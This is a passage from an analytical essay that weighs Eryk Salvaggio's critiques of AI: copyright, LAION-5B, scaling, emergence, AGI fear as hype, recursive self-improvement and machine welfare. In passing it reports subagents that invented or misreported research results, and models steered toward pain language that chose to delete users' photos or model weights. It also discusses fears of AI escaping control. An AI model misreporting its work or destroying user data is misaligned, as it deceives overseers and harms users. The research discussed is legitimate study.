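Both judges nevertheless found that the training was fair use. Chhabria rejected the learning myth but ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had barely argued that AI books would crowd out theirs. He said that such copying would often be illegal. Although Alsup accepted the myth, he held that Anthropic had no right to build a library of pirated books. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026.

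On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used case summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a rival search tool. The court held that this was not fair use but distinguished the tool from generative AI, as The Rio Times explains in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026). The ruling leaves open whether training generative AI on copyrighted work is fair use. The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November 2026, according to the Authors Alliance.

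Scholars also disagree about market harm. The US Copyright Office has suggested that new AI-generated works can count against fair use merely by competing in the same genre, such as romance. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* calls that view unconstitutional and argues that courts should give technological progress as much weight as creative work.

### LAION-5B

In January 2024, Salvaggio had made a different case against scraping, based on the content it collected. *LAION-5B, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the Original Sin of Generative AI* (Salvaggio, 2024) is about a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. LAION, a German nonprofit, released the dataset in 2022 with about 5.85 billion links to pictures on the web, each with a caption. (Salvaggio's figure of 2.3 billion matches the part with English captions.) The dataset didn't include the pictures, so anyone training a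 model had to download them.

According to Knowing Machines' *Models All the Way*, LAION's researchers wanted to assemble a training set fully automatically. Software collected image links from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and kept those whose captions seemed to match the pictures. The researchers advised against using the dataset for finished industrial products, but companies used it anyway.

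In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse. He identified more than 3,000 suspected cases, and outside organisations confirmed more than 1,000. LAION took the dataset offline, removed 2,236 links with the help of child-protection groups, and released the cleaned version as Re-LAION-5B on 30 August 2024, the day after the myths essay appeared.

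Salvaggio called the original release negligent because nobody had consulted child-safety experts or compared the links with existing lists of abusive material. He likened deploying a model without oversight to flying an airliner full of passengers on untested fuel. In his searches, he had found Nazi soldiers among the training pictures for "hero". He concluded that companies should have to know and disclose what they train on, and welcomed a bill in Congress that would have had the Federal Trade Commission set rules for this.

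The cleaned version supports the charge of negligence, because the lists worked and LAION could have used them in 2022. It also shows that people can repair a scraped dataset without abandoning scraping, though Salvaggio wanted more than a repair. He also worried that the abused children's features might influence ordinary generated pictures of children. A thousand links in 5.85 billion is about one in six million, so the effect on a typical picture is probably tiny, but the harm to those children doesn't depend on that effect.

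Salvaggio recognised that disclosing training data has drawbacks. Thiel could examine LAION-5B because it was open, while companies that kept their data secret faced no such report. After the scandal, websites shut down their tools for searching the dataset, so artists could no longer use them to check whether their work was in it. But an open dataset is also available to someone who wants to build a model for abuse.

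### Archives, datasets and consent

In research for the Flickr Foundation in 2024, Salvaggio looked at how personal photographs end up in training datasets. *The Ghost Stays in the Picture, Part 1* applies his contrast between archives and datasets to Flickr, which he considers both. The pictures are the same either way, but people who treat them as a dataset see them in bulk, and no single picture matters much to them.

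His main example is YFCC100M, a list of 99.2 million Flickr photographs that Yahoo's research lab published in 2014. Salvaggio (2024) recounts in *The Ghost Stays in the Picture, Part 2* that its makers hoped for better tools to navigate huge photo collections. OpenAI later used about 15 million entries to train CLIP, and LAION used CLIP to choose pictures for its own dataset. The photographers had all used Creative Commons licences, which let other people reuse a work on stated terms. Nearly 68 million of the photographs had licences that barred commercial use, yet Yahoo put no restrictions on the list.

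Those terms show what the photographers wanted, but they don't prove that anyone broke the law. A Creative Commons licence applies only where copyright requires permission, so it can't forbid training that a court considers fair use. Salvaggio (2023) called copyright insufficient because of gaps like this, and asked for data rights as well, in *A New Contract for Artists in the Age of Generative AI*. He also wanted to hold the companies that build the tools responsible, not users whose pictures happen to infringe.

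Training on images can disregard their context as well as consent. In *The Ghost Stays in the Picture, Part 3*, Salvaggio describes asking Midjourney for a "stereoview", a pair of photographs that look three-dimensional through a viewer. The results reminded him of American propaganda from the occupied Philippines, which had used this format. The Library of Congress keeps such photographs with their history, but Midjourney's images reproduced their look without it. He admits he can only speculate about the link because Midjourney's training data is closed.

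In his June 2024 essay, Salvaggio summarizes his position as context, consent and control. He thinks people should be able to decide where and by whom their data is used, know how it will be used, and refuse. In 2023 he had asked platforms for clear ways to opt out, but by 2024 he was complaining that opting out forces people to track down every new model. He took more interest in "preference signals", machine-readable labels that show developers which uses a creator accepts. Perault also likes these signals but wants compliance to be voluntary, while Salvaggio thinks they need some means of enforcement. The usual objection to licensing, that nobody can negotiate with millions of people, is much weaker here because software can easily skip a labelled picture.

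### Creativity

The creativity myth equates making art with producing artworks, which implies that a program that produces pictures is creative. Salvaggio thinks that a person can be creative with such a program, as he tries to be, but that the program only follows its assigned steps. He sees the same interest behind this myth and the learning myth, because a model that creates as people do seems entitled to use other people's work as they do.

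One reply is that audiences respond to works however they were made. In the interview, Salvaggio mentioned a study in which people preferred AI-generated poems to human ones, and he doubted that popularity was the right measure of a poem. His doubt is fair, but he had himself found more meaning in a note on a shop door than its writer put there.

Salvaggio's technical claim in the interview, that a model cannot reconsider its earlier steps, has held up less well. AI agents now do this routinely when they run a program they have written, read the error message and try a different approach. Salvaggio added that the change should come from the machine's own desire for personal expression, and nobody has shown that a model has such a desire. But this condition makes creativity depend on motive, so no picture or poem could show whether a model is creative.

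### Scaling and emergence

Salvaggio describes the scaling myth as the belief that more data or better training will fix many of AI's problems. He argues that it helps companies resist data-protection laws, often by pointing to competition from China, and justify data centres to investors. He granted in the essay that scaling had improved models, but by the interview a few months later, he thought progress from scale was "stalling".

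As a forecast about AI, that was wrong, since models improved enormously over the next two years. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author of the 2020 paper that made scaling laws famous, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, a figure outsiders have typically overestimated.

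This supports Salvaggio's doubts about size alone and his remark that smaller, carefully chosen datasets can do better. It doesn't support his wider position, because his definition of the myth included "better training", which is roughly what improved. Scale also remains important, and Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Salvaggio's claim about bias has held up better. He argued that scraping more data from the same biased sources won't remove the bias, and that "hate scales". Birhane and colleagues tested this in *Into the LAION's Den* (2023) by comparing a LAION dataset of 400 million pairs with one of two billion. The rate of hateful content in the captions was nearly 12% higher in the larger dataset. Filtering and later training can reduce how much of this content reaches users, but only if someone chooses to do them.

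The emergence myth is the belief that large models acquire new abilities simply through exposure to enough data. Salvaggio quotes the Google researchers Jason Wei and Yi Tay, who in 2022 defined emergent abilities as those absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and impossible to predict by extrapolation. He thinks the idea makes AI look closer to general intelligence than it is, which pleases investors and feeds fears of catastrophe. He prefers to explain emergence as a result of how researchers measure it.

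Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that a skill that improves steadily can seem to appear suddenly because of how it is scored. Suppose a test asks for a ten-digit number and gives no credit unless every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and the errors are independent, its chance of passing is p¹⁰. At 50% per digit it passes 0.1% of the time, at 80% it passes 11% of the time, and at 95% it passes 60% of the time.

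That explains many of the sudden jumps, but perhaps not all. Du, Zeng and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), tracked models' overall error in predicting text. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until that error fell below a threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

The measurement argument is about whether abilities appear suddenly. A model that gets 60% of the ten-digit answers right can do something the earlier model couldn't, even if the improvement was gradual. Salvaggio conflates the two questions and treats a good objection to claims of sudden improvement as an objection to claims of new ability.

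Salvaggio also suggested that models may seem to have new abilities because nobody knows what was in their training data. That uncertainty remains a serious problem for tests based on old exam questions, but it can't explain the theorems that AI systems have since been the first to prove. The abilities are real, though the myth as he worded it is false, because those systems also had a great deal of training beyond "pure exposure to data".

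## AGI, doom and self-improving AI as hype

Salvaggio criticized the fear of superintelligence long before he listed emergence among his myths. He says he wrote in 2017 that claims of "existential risk from AI" were a profitable marketing strategy, and he made the case at length in April 2023, in Cybernetic Forests' *Fear of AI is Profitable*. He was responding to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies. The signatories asked AI labs to pause training of any system more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Salvaggio disclosed that he had worked with FLI for about a month before resigning.

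Salvaggio argues that frightening predictions help AI companies by making their products seem powerful enough to deserve immense investment. If lawmakers respond by restricting AI to companies that seem trustworthy, they also shut out smaller competitors. And politicians who are worrying about a future machine aren't regulating automated policing or dealing with job losses. Salvaggio had seen the same distraction in human rights workshops, where people kept steering the discussion from present harms to what AI might do one day. He called this habit "butopia", in which people imagine a future with every problem solved but one, then treat that one as the priority. Talk of emergence adds to the fear by suggesting that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do nearly any intellectual task at or above human level, is near.

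When Salvaggio calls this fear hype, he mostly means that it serves the companies, rather than that it is false or that the people voicing it are insincere. He doesn't try to prove that AI could never escape human control. In 2023 he argued that the fear had no good grounds because it assumed that a language model would become conscious once it had absorbed enough language. He was right that this is speculative, but the fear doesn't depend on it. The letter asked about minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and a machine could do all of that without feeling anything, just as chess programs already outsmart every human player.

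Salvaggio came closest to alleging bad faith when he noted that Elon Musk had funded both FLI and OpenAI and had signed the letter. "It's more like a cabal," he wrote, though later in the essay he allowed that the proposal could be "well-intentioned". A pause would have protected GPT-4 from stronger rivals but would also have kept OpenAI from training a successor.

The charge of insincerity fits even less well with people whose warnings work against the companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to quit. The next month, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal (November 2026).

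The claim about profit is stronger, at least for warnings that come from the companies. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that AI that builds its own successors could bring "enormous good" but might also lead people to lose control. Both prospects make the company's technology look momentous. Critics were still making Salvaggio's argument in a BBC article excerpted in Information for Practice's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*, where technology leaders reply that they are only warning people about an inevitable future.

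But Salvaggio shows a motive for the hype without showing much effect from it. His example of political influence is a post by Senator Chris Murphy, who wrote that ChatGPT had decided to teach itself chemistry. Murphy was badly informed, but Salvaggio doesn't show that this prevented any law against present harms. Fear can also hurt the companies, since the nonprofits' lawsuit cites warnings from the companies' own leaders.

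### From parrots to flocks

In 2023 Salvaggio could point to ChatGPT's frequent mistakes in chemistry as a reason to doubt the alarm. In *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* (February 2026), he no longer relies on such mistakes. He grants that the technology is advancing and that agents can write code and rewrite it until it works. He warns fellow critics against adding "and it doesn't even work!" to their objections, because a system that didn't work wouldn't threaten anyone's job.

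The title extends a metaphor from 2021, when Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell called a language model a "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). In their definition, quoted in the literary essay *ChatGPT in Deep Time*, such a system stitches together sequences of language from its training data according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning". Salvaggio calls a set of these models a "stochastic flock" when their outputs feed into one another. For example, one agent might write a program while another tests it.

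How well a flock corrects its own mistakes depends on how much its members differ. Suppose five agents each answer a question correctly 80% of the time and go with the majority. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. If they are copies of one model that all make the same mistakes, voting leaves them at 80%.

Salvaggio expects errors to accumulate unnoticed. He worries about "slopware", software that AI agents produce faster than anyone can properly review. An agent might build a single man a budgeting program with a fixed number that suits his household but could lead to overdraft fees for a single mother. If governments let agents make benefits decisions, a retiree who wrongly loses a pension would have to find the error. He also objects to the resources that agents consume and to treating every social problem as a coding problem. None of these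 problems requires AGI. Better agents will make fewer mistakes, but people will also have less reason to check for them.

Salvaggio intended the essay as a defence of Bender's work, but she did not welcome it as one. His *On Flocks*, in Cybernetic Forests, reproduces their exchange on the social network Bluesky. The exchange began when Salvaggio posted that he was "kind of done" with the parrot metaphor, by which he meant using it for agents, because people stopped listening when they heard it. Bender replied that the hostility to the metaphor had to do with misogyny, and that he should use his privilege instead of abandoning the field. Salvaggio agreed about the misogyny, but said he was giving up only his own extension of the metaphor, partly because he feared misrepresenting hers.

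A week later Bender read the essay and objected to its first sentence, "AI technology is advancing." She asked which systems he meant by "AI", a term she had already urged him to drop, and how he was measuring the advance. He replied that he meant language models, particularly those that write code, and that the experience of using them had advanced. He was retreating from the essay, where he had also told readers to expect "true advances in the models". Bender was right to ask for a measurement, because it is possible to test whether agents now finish jobs they used to fail.

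Bender also asked whom Salvaggio was arguing with, since she and Alex Hanna had raised the same concerns in their book *The AI Con*. Salvaggio had not read it. He was responding to the writer Dan Kagan-Kans, who had argued that the parrot metaphor led the left to consider questions about AI's abilities settled. When Bender asked Salvaggio what he thought the models could do that her paper denied, he said that they generate text, code or images, which are sometimes what people asked for.

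Salvaggio couldn't tell where the two of them disagreed, apart from his own "small" quibble that some fields define "meaning" so that machine-written text can have it. He reads the parrot metaphor as a description of how the text is produced, not as a limit on what the system can do. That is the most defensible reading, because a program can pass its tests whether or not its author understood it. But on that reading, the metaphor can't be used to predict how capable the next model will be.

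### The argument against recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system builds a better successor, which builds a better one in turn. In 1965 the mathematician Irving John Good predicted that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Salvaggio disputes the current version of the idea in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (November 2026), which he published in the week that Anthropic was due to start selling shares. His argument runs roughly as follows:

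1. Many of the recent gains in coding and mathematics come from training on answers that software can check.
2. Research also takes judgment, which software can't check in this way.
3. A closed loop with no new source of variety repeats itself.
4. Progress on checkable tasks therefore doesn't show that AI can keep improving itself.

The training in the first premise is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In a common version, a model might try a programming problem eight times. If two of its programs pass the tests, the average score is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. The software adjusts the model to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Salvaggio adds that this training explains the new abilities "rather than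 diminishing them".

He bases the premise about judgment on *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026). They took one question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so that an agent couldn't look up the answers. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other asked how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles what a model was built to handle. For each question, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credits and extra computing power. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would. The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

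The agents did nearly all of the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments. The graders found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own. But the agents tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too early. One planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, then spent the rest of its time on a paper arguing that no solution of that kind existed. The agents' own automated reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their credits unspent.

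This is good evidence for Salvaggio's second premise, but he overstates it. He describes the agents as repeating themselves into a microphone, when their first mistake was to drop promising ideas. He also quotes the statement that agents "can't hill-climb their way into choosing a set of candidate hypotheses". (Hill-climbing means making small changes and keeping those that raise a score.) Kirgis and colleagues wrote this in their introduction as a reason for doing the study, and the agents then chose hypotheses fairly well. On five occasions a subordinate agent invented or misreported a result, and the agent in charge caught the error each time, which also counts against Salvaggio's picture of the flock.

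The study has other limits. Both graders were coauthors and knew that an AI had written the papers. The core team also discloses its own doubts about runaway self-improvement. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, but when it repeated one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and agent software, that model failed in much the same way.

### Faster research and new proofs

Other evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up research. According to Salvaggio, METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much last year as they previously would have in two years. METR attributed 80% of this acceleration to AI help with coding, "with substantial uncertainty". Outsiders can't fully check the report because Anthropic, which commissioned it, redacted the evidence that METR found most useful.

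In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it doesn't measure how well Claude chooses what to work on.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, compares AI with people more directly. AI agents at Anthropic looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But the agents could measure each failure and see whether a change had helped, and Salvaggio's first premise predicts success in that sort of research.

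Computers can also check mathematical proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponentially long to solve. Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the result came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Anthropic posted a separate refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). One of its internal models had found the core algorithm without human input, ten days before OpenAI released its result. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November.

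The first premise explains why developers can train models to produce these proofs, but the proofs also count against the second. A checker can confirm a finished proof, but not whether a partial idea is worth pursuing. Anyone working on a famous open problem has to choose between approaches and abandon the bad ones, often without a score to guide them. That is a large part of what Salvaggio means by judgment, and AI now has enough of it to succeed where generations of mathematicians failed. The second premise holds up better for deciding which questions matter and when an ordinary research paper is good enough, because no checker can settle those even after the work is done.

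The third premise applies only if the loop is closed, as when a microphone howls because it keeps picking up its own sound from a nearby speaker. An agent that trains a small model and finds that the model performs badly has learned something that wasn't in the agent's earlier output. Salvaggio grants that a loop with enough variety in its input is not impossible. His objection is to copies of one model working only on tasks that software can grade, and AI companies aren't limited to that arrangement.

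Suppose he is right, though, and people have to keep supplying the judgment. If judgment takes a fifth of the time in a research project and AI does everything else instantly, research will go five times as fast, but no faster until AI takes over some of the judgment. That limit would prevent Good's explosion, but five years of progress every year would still be an enormous change. Nobody knows the real fraction, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research.

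### Machine feeling

Salvaggio stated his view of machine feeling in the title of his May 2025 essay, "Machines Cannot Feel or Think, but Humans Can, and Ought To". He returned to the subject in *What the 'AI Torture Chamber' Debate Got Wrong About the Research* (November 2026), after someone built a website where visitors could talk to small models while a signal pushed the models toward the language of pain. The idea came from *The Pain Axis* by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), who recorded models' internal activity on sentences about painful situations and on comparison sentences, then subtracted one average from the other. When they added the difference to the models' activity, the models wrote about worthlessness and failure. In a test with labelled buttons, altered Qwen 2.5 models chose to delete a user's photos, another model's weights or their own in 50–94% of trials, compared with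 0–5% for unaltered models.

Salvaggio compares this to a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic amplified a model's internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model answered as if it were the bridge, but nobody concluded that it was. He is right that the newer experiment doesn't show conscious pain, and Tagliabue and colleagues don't claim that it does. But his comparison settles less than it seems to, because a model that talks like a bridge can't function as one, whereas some philosophers think that a state is pain because of what it does, such as making a creature try to escape it. Even by that standard the evidence is weak, because the models chose the harmful buttons when they got no relief in return. The result still needs an explanation, since a fear signal of the same strength didn't have this effect.

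There is reason to take model welfare seriously even without believing that current models suffer. Nobody has an agreed test for consciousness in a machine, and companies run these models in enormous numbers, so even a small chance of suffering could justify easy precautions. Not building torture chambers for fun is among the easiest. Cameron Berg, one of the paper's authors, called the project "gratuitously cruel" and "corrupting", and it could corrupt its users even if the models feel nothing. Salvaggio also thinks that effect is worth discussing. More demanding precautions are harder to justify, because nobody has a good way to estimate the odds that a model can suffer.
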